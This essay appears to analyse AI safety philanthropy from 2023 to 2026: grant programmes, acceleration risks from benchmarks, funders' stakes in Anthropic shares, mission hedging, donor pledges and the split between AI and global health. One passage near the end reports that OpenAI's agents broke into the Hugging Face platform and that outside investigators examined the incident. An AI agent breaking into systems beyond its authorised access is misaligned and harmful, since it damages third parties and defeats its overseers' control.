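| LTFF | A typical year until 2024 | 100 to 200 | $5 million to $6 million | $25,000 to $60,000 |
| LTFF | 2025 | 20 | $1.2 million | $58,000 |
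| BlueDot, rapid grants | Up to November 2026 | 1,181 | $3.5 million | $3,000 |
| BlueDot, career grants | Up to November 2026 | 95 | $5.7 million | $59,000 |

Small grants have therefore continued after the LTFF, but they depend more on Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, than the table shows. It granted BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it gave BlueDot its own programme for people changing careers, with money to run it.

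Remmelt Ellen's objection about staff who end up at AI companies also applies to the career grants. One LTFF manager argued in 2023 that a shortage of independent money was the greater danger. The manager knew people applying for jobs improving Anthropic's models because they wanted something close to safety work and couldn't find it elsewhere. If that is typical, paying such people to work independently keeps them from joining the companies. A second manager agreed that this was true while the fund had so little money, but expected grants to beginners to speed AI up more than grants to people Anthropic would already hire.

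### Tests that companies can train for

Independent research can still speed AI up if companies use the results. Open Philanthropy had this danger in mind in November 2023, when it started a programme by asking for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. It wanted to know how close AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, were to doing consequential work in the real world.

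Ajeya Cotra, whose team ran the programme, said she expected it to bring superhuman AI sooner. In her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she explained that a good test might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their models more efficiently. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm. If superhuman AI was coming soon, the tests would help convince people of it and allow rules that became stricter as models became more capable.

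Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step alone, whoever overrates it most is likely to take it. She asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether the programme would do more good than harm. Thirty answered: 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who did not reply were opposed, a majority of the 47 were in favour.

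The respondents included Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, but Cotra had also asked sceptics. Oliver Habryka, who had closed the Lightcone offices a few months earlier, leaned positive. He would have objected to a $5 million training run, but not to experiments costing less than about $1 million. Nate Soares had no idea whether the programme was good. He feared that the tests would give people false confidence, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding when a test showed danger.

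Cotra made the grants, but she treated faster AI as a downside of them, published that view, and gave other people a chance to object. This is better evidence that the critique influenced a funder than anything in Alexander Berger's annual reviews.

The disagreement returned in July 2024 with a forum post about two of the grants, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (defun, 2024). Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton University had received $1,045,620, and Graham Neubig's at Carnegie Mellon University had received $547,452. Narasimhan's stated goal was to build intelligent agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an agent that writes software. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had said beforehand that grantees would need to build capable agents to see what existing models could do, but that he expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement.

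One reader, Owen, replied that it can make sense to pay somebody for useful work even if that person also does harmful work. Owen added that a benchmark is easy to inspect, so the funder can tell whether it got what it paid for, and that the project may take up time the researcher would have spent on something worse. Owen accepted that companies might progress faster by using a benchmark as a target, but thought they would probably find another target without it, while the public might not get another equally good measurement. Owen was unsure whether the benchmarks would be any good.

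By one reader's count, about two thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. It is hard to tell whether they changed many minds. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post listed company revenue, personal use of AI and agents that write software as reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, and people can notice all of these without a special test. The post also listed progress in capabilities, which people judge partly by benchmarks.

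Epoch AI's *Funders* is unusually frank about the same risk, acknowledging that many of the organisation's projects may help advance AI, including a mathematics benchmark developed with OpenAI. Epoch AI's staff disagree about whether AI progress is good for the world, and the organisation takes no side. It chooses projects for what they teach the public. A donor who gives Epoch AI $68 million is therefore not funding a slowdown, and has to believe that better public information justifies some help to the AI companies.

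### Is the spillover large enough to matter?

Critics worry most about a repeat of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety method that companies turned into products. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution's research, helped establish the method at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Resolution cites this as one of his qualifications. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research nonprofit says it hopes its work could prove as transformative as RLHF was, a comparison Habryka would probably read as a warning.

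The usual reply is that commercial research advances AI far more than safety research does by accident. The LTFF manager who worried about people going to Anthropic argued that when people from the AI safety community had advanced AI's capabilities, they had nearly always done so on purpose. GPT-3, for example, was not an accidental product of alignment research. The manager guessed that research does about ten times as much for a goal it is aimed at as for one it helps only incidentally.

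On that guess, spending all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion on safety research would advance AI about as much as spending $100 million on advancing it deliberately. The AI companies spend far more than $100 million, so the safety research should have little effect on when advanced AI arrives.

But the manager made an exception for the people who applied RLHF to products. The exception is important because the tenfold discount describes typical research, and a single method that removes an obstacle for every company can matter more than hundreds of typical projects. It is also unclear whether RLHF should count as safety research in the calculation. If the people who applied it to products meant to improve those products, RLHF supports the manager's claim that most advances were deliberate. The discount also fits benchmarks poorly, because companies can train directly toward a score.

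Resolution's plans show how hard it would be to avoid all spillover. It wants AI systems to do much of its research, so it needs ways to catch their mistakes and get them to choose promising questions. Companies that want AI to improve their own models need the same methods. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly after checking whether its results could also be used to cause harm. How much that check limits spillover depends on whether Resolution will withhold results that would help with safety but also help companies build stronger models.

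### How independent the research is

Research groups outside the AI companies can still need their products. Resolution will buy large amounts of AI output for its automated research, and the tools it has mentioned include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some grant money for independent research therefore goes to the AI companies, although these purchases are tiny compared with what their other customers pay.

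Resolution depends more heavily on AI companies' permission to study their models. It expects companies to withhold some of their newest models from the public for long periods, and perhaps to refuse access to outsiders who lack strong security. This is one reason its founders wanted a large organisation that could afford good security. But researchers who need a company's permission to study its best model have a reason to keep their criticism polite, which makes the founders' plan to speak loudly from outside the companies harder to carry out.

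Companies fund some outside research directly. FAR.AI's donors include Coefficient Giving, SFF and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. OpenAI promised $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* to the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The programme's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and it has £27 million for its first 60 grants and further research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing power for safety and security research in Britain. Nvidia valued this at $250 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

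Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it insists on editorial control over its publications and charges at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors do not subsidise the companies. It also invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, is stricter and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

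Research groups that are independent of the AI companies can still depend on Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder so far. Based on totals of the estimates in Manifund's table, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the listed AI safety money in 2025 and would supply about 54 percent in 2026, though these totals are rough and count some money twice. The second-largest entry for 2026 is an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a wider mix of funders is not necessarily more independent of the companies.

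### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

People also move between funders and companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025, after Holden Karnofsky had already done so. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Irving moved the other way, working at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining government and then Resolution. Two of Carlsmith's colleagues left Open Philanthropy for research nonprofits in 2025. Coefficient Giving now wants more people to leave the companies, and its Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

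Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) accepted much of the acceleration critique. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had played a meaningful role in speeding up AI, citing Dario Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He thought the technology had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

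He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set an example for its competitors and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that the comparison also depends on what its employees would be doing instead. He also thought that a person could do good at a company that did harm overall, so his decision did not depend entirely on his opinion of Anthropic.

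He joined Anthropic despite the objection that people should restrain AI from outside the companies. He strongly supports restraint, but thinks someone also has to learn how to make advanced systems safe, because the world may fail to stop building them. He had less of an answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

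Carlsmith also worried that joining Anthropic would look like an endorsement, so he published his disagreements with the company. Wei Dai, by contrast, had kept quiet for two years after refusing to invest. Carlsmith arranged to write freely about AI in general, but he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there.

One commenter thought the post made a better case for refusing the job than for taking it, and suggested that Carlsmith could lobby for an international treaty instead. Another replied that he had simply weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith called the decision uncertain and said he would leave if he came to think it was a mistake.

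A reader of the same post on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was willing to take Anthropic shares as part of his pay. Someone who helps decide how Claude should behave might one day have to say that further training is unsafe, and the reader thought such a person should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose their value, but he admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

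## 2025 to 2026: Company shares as a source of safety money

The donors who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 and 2022 did so when the company was valued at a few billion dollars at most. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Those who kept their shares can now give away far more than they invested, but they also have much more to lose if a government restrains Anthropic.

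### What became of the early shares

An Anthropic shareholder who wants to help a cause can sell the shares and donate the cash, donate the shares, or keep them and promise to give later. Selling ends the shareholder's financial interest in the company's success, while donating the shares passes that interest to the recipient. Someone who keeps the shares for charity still has a reason to want the company to do well, because they will then have more to give. In all three cases, Anthropic keeps the money it received when it issued the shares.

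The managers winding up FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, to help repay customers and other creditors. That was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, but the sale produced no money for AI safety. When Anthropic later went public, 5 percent of the company, well under half the fraction FTX had bought, was worth $75 billion.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave away their stake in Anthropic in 2025. A spokesperson said they did not want to profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Remmelt Ellen says Holden Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to buy the shares.

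The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake, so outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the shares or whether it funds AI policy work. The couple no longer gain personally when Anthropic does well, but if the nonprofit does both, causes they care about may gain. Their conflict of interest is smaller, but it may not be gone.

Jaan Tallinn seems to have kept most of his shares, at least until 2025. When asked that year whether he had managed to take any profit out of Anthropic, he did not answer directly but said that the difficulty of selling shares was a big constraint on his giving.

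The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, was a nonprofit from the start, so it held its Anthropic shares for charity. Manifund estimates that Macroscopic's AI safety grants will rise from $30 million in 2025 to as much as $100 million in 2026. Sales of Anthropic shares could explain the increase, but the money could also come from Macroscopic's investments in other companies.

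### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Tallinn says people often ask him why someone who worries about AI would invest in it. When he answered Ellen in 2025, he first claimed that Anthropic's founders would have found the money anyway, which is doubtful for the company's early years. His other two reasons don't depend on that claim. He gives away more when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. He added that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed roughly the same policy.

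Tallinn also conceded that the criticism is fair if his decision is treated as a policy for everyone in his position. Each worried investor may be right that someone else would put up the money if they didn't, but together they supply a good part of it. He was borrowing from functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

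Wei Dai, whose refusal to buy Anthropic shares had prompted the remark, did not want to be defended on these grounds. He had refused for more ordinary reasons, and he thinks people differ so much in their appetite for risk and opinions about AI that one person's choice determines almost nobody else's. If Dai is right, Tallinn has less reason to worry, because if he had refused, he would have withheld only his own money.

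### Mission hedging

Together, Tallinn's second and third reasons are an argument for mission hedging, effective altruists' term for holding assets that gain value in scenarios where one's cause needs more money.

A donor has $100 million to invest now and give away in five years. The donor thinks AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. If it advances fast, shares in AI companies rise to two and a half times their price, and if it advances slowly, they lose half their value. A fund of ordinary companies grows by half either way. Both investments are therefore worth $150 million on average.

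The donor also expects each dollar spent on AI safety to do three times as much good in the fast world. One unit is the good that $1 million does in the slow world.

| Investment | Fast world | Slow world | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $250 million, 750 units | $50 million, 50 units | 400 units |
| Ordinary fund | $150 million, 450 units | $150 million, 150 units | 300 units |

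The AI shares do a third more good although they earn no more on average, because they pay out when money is most useful.

This assumes that the last million does as much good as the first. Under Open Philanthropy's default assumption, that good grows with the logarithm of the money in a field, the donor should be more cautious. If the donor were the field's only funder, with *F* million dollars to give in the fast world and *S* million in the slow one, they would maximise 3 ln *F* + ln *S* by putting $75 million into AI shares and $25 million into the ordinary fund. They would then have $225 million in the fast world, where money is three times as useful, and $75 million in the slow one.

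### When the hedge fails

A donor can give away the gains only if someone buys the shares in time. Tallinn admitted that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well" if advanced AI is very near. In the example, a donor who puts everything into AI shares has to sell at least 73 percent of them in time in the fast world, or the ordinary fund would have done more good.

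Tallinn's record fits this worry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly total was $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to Manifund, and Tallinn's part of the 2026 main round was $34 million. Anthropic's value rose from about $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November, but so far his giving through the fund has not risen with his wealth. These figures are incomplete, since he said in 2025 that the fund's published list left out about half of his philanthropy, and in 2026 he also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. He blamed the swings in his giving on cryptocurrency prices as well as shares he could not sell.

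The stock market listing should make his shares easier to sell. If he does not give much more in 2027 and 2028, the claim that his philanthropy grows with his wealth will look considerably weaker.

A hedge on one company can also fail even if AI as a whole does not. In October 2026 Austin Chen wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a list of unresolved problems for a meeting on AI safety strategy, and collected comments from about five people. Chen (2026) asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied to AI.

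Another comment was that a crash might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less in that world. That is the slow world of the example, in which a hedger should accept the loss. But Chen also mentions the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. AI would then keep advancing while Anthropic's shares became worthless, leaving the donor poor in the fast world. Spreading the money over several AI companies and chipmakers would reduce this risk.

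A share-price crash would hurt safety groups even if AI progress also slowed, because they have hired staff and signed leases based on donors' promises. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* is more pessimistic than Chen's commenter, arguing that the case for checking AI companies would grow stronger as the money for it shrank. That seems right if investors panic while the technology keeps improving, but the commenter's view is more convincing if the technology has stalled.

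### If the purchase itself speeds AI up

In the example, the two worlds are equally likely whatever the donor does. According to the acceleration critique, buying the shares makes the fast world more likely. Suppose it raises the chance of the fast world by *p*, and that the fast world is worse than the slow one by *H* units. The hedge gained 100 units over the ordinary fund, so buying does good only if *pH* is less than roughly 100. A donor who thinks the fast world is worse by 100,000 units, equivalent to wasting $100 billion of safety spending in the slow world, should refuse to buy if the purchase raises the chance of the fast world by more than 0.1 percentage points.

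*p* is very small for a donor who buys quietly on the stock exchange, and since November 2026 anyone has been able to hedge this way with Anthropic shares. Tallinn's money went directly to the company in 2021. He will have made a far larger profit than any later buyer, but he ran a much greater risk of speeding AI up. Mission hedging is a good argument for owning AI shares, but it is less convincing as a defence of buying them from a new company that might otherwise have struggled to find investors.

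Ellen also objected that investors find it socially harder to criticise a company once they own part of it. Tallinn's support for the pause letter and the Center for AI Policy shows that he hasn't gone quiet about AI, but both efforts were aimed at the whole industry. Whether he publicly criticises Anthropic would be a better test of this objection.

### Coefficient Giving's shares and the malaria charity

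Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Under a rule it published on 22 October 2026, any shares it receives from these investments will normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity that pays for bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens in companies, and that investing lets the funder support this work on a large scale while returning some of the value to charity.

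According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments before the end of 2027, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, but will still give mainly through grants. The malaria charity warned its other donors that the shares would produce no cash for some time.

Whether this is lab investment again depends on which companies receive the money. Coefficient Giving justifies the investments by the companies' safety and biosecurity work. Such companies might test AI models for others or detect new pathogens, and neither kind would be a frontier AI company. But a company founded to do safety research could become one, as Anthropic did, and giving away the shares would not prevent that. Even a company that never trains a large model might sell tools that help others train theirs.

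Coefficient Giving wants its work on AI policy to be credibly independent, so by default it and Good Ventures will keep no financial interest in the companies they invest in. This rule addresses the complaint from people like Ted Cruz and Holly Elmore, who accused the funder of serving companies its donors partly owned. It doesn't address the acceleration critique, which is about what a company does with the money, because the company receives the same amount whoever ends up with the shares.

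The rule is a clear improvement on Moskovitz's purchase of Anthropic shares in his own name, because a malaria charity has no part in writing AI laws and the destination of the shares is public. An indirect conflict of interest could remain. Coefficient Giving (2026) gave the same charity $212 million in cash in August, and money from the shares could eventually replace some of that funding, leaving Good Ventures with more to spend elsewhere. This is a minor worry for now, since Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised far more for malaria than the shares are likely to bring in (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

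The rule applies to shares that Coefficient Giving acquires by investing. It does not stop Anthropic's founders or staff from donating to Coefficient Giving with money they made from their own shares, and those sums could be much larger.

### Anthropic's debut and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Pollard values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the IPO price. That implies the founders held about $140 billion in total, an average of $20 billion each, and would keep an average of about $4 billion each after meeting their pledges.

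In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the debut, Anthropic also committed 5 percent of its own shares to a new charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half of a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first 5 percent would be worth $75 billion. At $2.25 trillion, the board could raise the commitment to 7 percent, worth about $158 billion.

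Little of this money may go to AI safety. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value, and it wants to use the fund for other things, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Its main example is workers who lose out because of AI. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will decide where the money goes. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The promise doesn't cover donations from Anthropic itself, such as the $20 million it gave to Public First Action.

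Employees are a more likely source of safety money. Anthropic has about 5,300 of them, and it adds shares of its own when they give theirs to charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of employees take part in donation matching, and that early employees could have each dollar they gave matched with three more. Under those terms, a $1 million gift of shares from an early employee would have sent $4 million to charity.

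Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nobody yet knows what the staff will do. The delay is short compared with the years Tallinn has waited.

In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) doubts that all of them will follow through. She thinks people who judge actions by their consequences easily persuade themselves that a comfortable life serves the general good. She also retells a former employee's story of being asked in a job interview whether he would commit two thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer, and left before he received any shares. If candidates felt pressured, some of the pledges may be weaker than they look. The interview question also suggests that somebody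 at Anthropic took giving seriously well before there was any publicity to gain from it.

The doubters have some historical support. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe", though he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion for charity. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean $37 billion. If 3 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to the field in 2026. Ransohoff's estimate is very sensitive to share prices. TNW notes that the yearly sum could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors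 gave faster. It could also fall sharply if valuations dropped.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will be the two main channels for the new money. The foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. It also legally controls the company because it can appoint the board. Anthropic's charitable fund, by contrast, is controlled by Anthropic itself.

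The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Its AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and safety researchers had no way to apply for money, according to Manifund.

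The foundation's independence is hard to assess without that list. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost it about $13 billion, a hundred times the grants it was finalising in June. The foundation can also use its power over the board to make OpenAI more careful, which is much more direct than paying outsiders to study the company. How it uses that power may matter more for safety than its grants.

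### Whether safety groups can afford to criticise Anthropic

Early in 2026, a critic within the effective altruism movement argued that Anthropic's wealth would weaken the groups that are supposed to watch over the company. Effective altruists had chosen AI safety as a leading cause, and some of them joined Anthropic because of it and became rich. The critic expected them to give some of that money to groups that test AI models, study AI companies and propose laws. Those groups would then come to depend on people who gain when Anthropic does well.

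If Anthropic's staff mostly give to projects that seem sensible to them, a group whose tests fit into Anthropic's voluntary policies will grow, while a group that wants to halt Anthropic's main work probably won't. After some years the field would contain more people who think Anthropic is broadly on the right track, even if no donor threatened anyone and every donor and researcher was honest. The critic compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers sincere, the institute finds it harder to report that a drug doesn't work.

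The critic thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable because it gets so little feedback. A malaria charity can count cases and will eventually notice a bad programme, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research group prevented. Donors therefore rely on experts to judge which work is good, and many of those experts work at AI companies or have friends who do. A reader of the essay added that the selection begins earlier, when Anthropic decides whom to hire and people decide whether they are willing to work there.

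The obvious reply is that people are paying for what they believe in, as donors always do. The critic answers that a group has lost its independence once it relies too heavily on its funders to publish something that would hurt them, even if it has nothing like that to publish yet. This demanding standard would also count against groups that depend on Moskovitz or Tallinn, whatever those two think about Anthropic.

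Anthropic's staff also may not all give in similar ways. They number in the thousands, some dislike the company's recent decisions, and a few may fund campaigns against it. The critic accepts this but says the argument only requires their outlooks to be broadly similar. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, are also spending more on AI safety and governance, and if that spending grew quickly enough, no single source of money would dominate.

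Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He thinks philanthropists should pay for safeguards because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

He can point to a case where this worked. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, according to TNW.

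The case is less reassuring about Anthropic, because Coefficient Giving's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook and the company under investigation was OpenAI, which had invited the researchers in. A harder test would be whether Anthropic's staff kept funding a group that depends on their gifts after it published something that cost Anthropic a great deal of money. If they did, the critic's objection would be much weaker.

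The critic proposed some tests of the argument, to be checked within five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest of the field.
- METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other outside donors made up the difference.

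The 40 percent mark is close. The funders in Manifund's table expected to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, though that total counts some money twice. If all of it came from other sources and the amount stayed the same, donors with Anthropic shares would need to give about $1.2 billion a year to reach 40 percent, which is 1.1 percent of what the founders have pledged. Passing the mark would show that the field had become dependent on them, but groups in the field might still speak freely.

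The prediction about slower growth is closer to what the critic fears, but it will be hard to interpret. Pause campaigns and lobbying groups were short of money well before Anthropic's staff could sell many shares, and whatever held them back then will probably continue to. It would be stronger evidence if groups that had been growing well shrank after they called for limits on Anthropic.

Some funders have tried to protect their independence. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy, and it lets no single donor dominate. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year and was aiming for about $100 million. A fund of that size can therefore operate without AI companies' money, though $100 million is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety. A research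 group that takes money from Astralis can also take money from Anthropic's staff, in which case Astralis's refusal does little to protect the group's independence.

Anthropic's staff could instead copy Coefficient Giving's rule and give their shares to charities that have no part in AI policy. That would remove most of the conflict of interest, but AI safety groups would get none of the money.

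## 2025 to 2026: More money for AI or a wider spread of causes

In 2026, Coefficient Giving sharply increased its giving to both AI and global health. Its spending gives little sign that it doubts AI grants do good, since a donor with such doubts could fund something else, such as bed nets.

### How the largest funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50 percent more than the year before, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $670 million. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion that year.

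| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All giving | about $670 million | just over $1 billion | $2 billion expected |
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| AI's share | 25 percent | 35 percent | 50 percent |
| Everything else | about $500 million | about $650 million | about $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
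| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | about $100 million planned | $1 billion promised |

AI's share of giving doubled in two years, but the amount left for other causes also doubled. AI and other causes had competed for money in 2023, when Open Philanthropy cut its giving to GiveWell's charities while planning to spend more on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' available assets grew by roughly 50 percent between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

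The 2026 figures can't all be money that charities will receive in 2026, because those for AI, GiveWell and biosecurity alone total more than $2 billion. Some of the AI commitments cover several years, and much of the GiveWell money will probably arrive late. By 30 November, Reid had counted 30 grants worth $373.4 million, a little over a third of the promised $1 billion.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called that promise a "one-off surge". Four months later, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The promises for 2026 to 2028 average $1.5 billion a year, more than three times the $418 million that GiveWell granted in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1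 Billion Commitment* (2026). If Coefficient Giving's AI commitments stayed near $1 billion a year, GiveWell would receive more than AI over those three years.

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving gave the Against Malaria Foundation $212 million as part of a $276 million grant, and GiveWell contributed the rest. The grant will buy about 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving cites GiveWell's estimate that the nets and their distribution will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. Some of the $212 million came out of the $1 billion promised to GiveWell, so adding the two would count that part twice.

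Coefficient Giving says its giving to farm animal welfare is also growing significantly in 2026, but it did not publish a total alongside its AI figures. Its farm animal welfare grants have mostly paid for campaigns that press companies to treat animals better, and it estimates that these grants have improved the lives of more than three billion animals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives a much larger share of its money to AI. A forum user who sorted the 89 organisations in its 2025 round by cause estimated that AI received about $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86 percent, and biosecurity about $2.6 million. Because some groups work on several causes, AI's share could be from 82 to 89 percent. The same user thought earlier rounds had given more to other dangers, such as nuclear war.

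SFF's estimates for 2026 left $6 million to $12 million outside its main round, presumably for the separate rounds on animal welfare and climate change. That would have been 30 percent of the estimated total, but the main round then grew to $63 million. Even if the other rounds paid out $12 million, they would make up only about 16 percent of the year's giving.

Trends for effective altruism as a whole are harder to establish. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first reported that the movement's grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was displacing global health. Readers pointed out that some funders were missing, and one warned that Open Philanthropy's database might omit up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The post's writer withdrew some of these conclusions after adding more data.

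### The case for concentrating on AI

People who want most new money to go to AI argue that its effects could be enormous, that there is little time left to influence them, that few other donors fund this work, and that good projects lack money.

Alexander Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving took up AI safety because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that malaria nets look much less valuable if AI may kill everyone within a few years. Another replied that nets last only about three years anyway. A third objected that most of the benefit in the usual estimates comes from young children living full lives and earning more for about 40 years.

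The third commenter is right about the estimates, but someone who sees a 10 percent chance that AI will soon kill everyone should value nets only about 10 percent less, which is a weak reason to stop buying them. The stronger argument for AI grants is that they might lower the danger, but that argument holds only if the grants don't raise it instead.

Berger has gradually come to accept the argument from urgency. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had kept half expecting AI progress to slow, but now treats continued fast progress as the default. He conceded in a footnote that the same kind of extrapolation can drive financial bubbles.

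But expecting transformative AI soon is also a reason to give to global health quickly. Coefficient Giving listed AI's rapid advance as a secondary reason for the $1 billion it promised to GiveWell. If people handle transformative AI safely, the world may become so much richer that it needs less health aid, which would mean that money for health does more good now than later. Donors who expect AI soon therefore have reason to give quickly whichever cause they prefer, and less reason to fund AI projects that need many years to produce results.

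The claim that few others fund the work was clearly true in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety. Berger says Redwood Research would not exist without philanthropy. The claim is weaker now that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff have billions to give away. AI companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research, because customers want to know how a product reaches its answers. They have much less reason to pay for research that might support strict limits on them.

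Donors looking for neglected work can also find it outside AI, because global health has lost some of its other funders. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that total foreign aid fell by more than 20 percent in 2025. The funder responded by starting a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep. Without the August grant, 10 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have had no money for nets in the 2027 to 2029 campaigns.

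### Too few people to choose the grants

It is harder to say whether good AI projects lack money, because staff time limits Coefficient Giving's grantmaking more than money does. In spring 2026, it told potential applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. At those rates, giving away $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 grantmakers.

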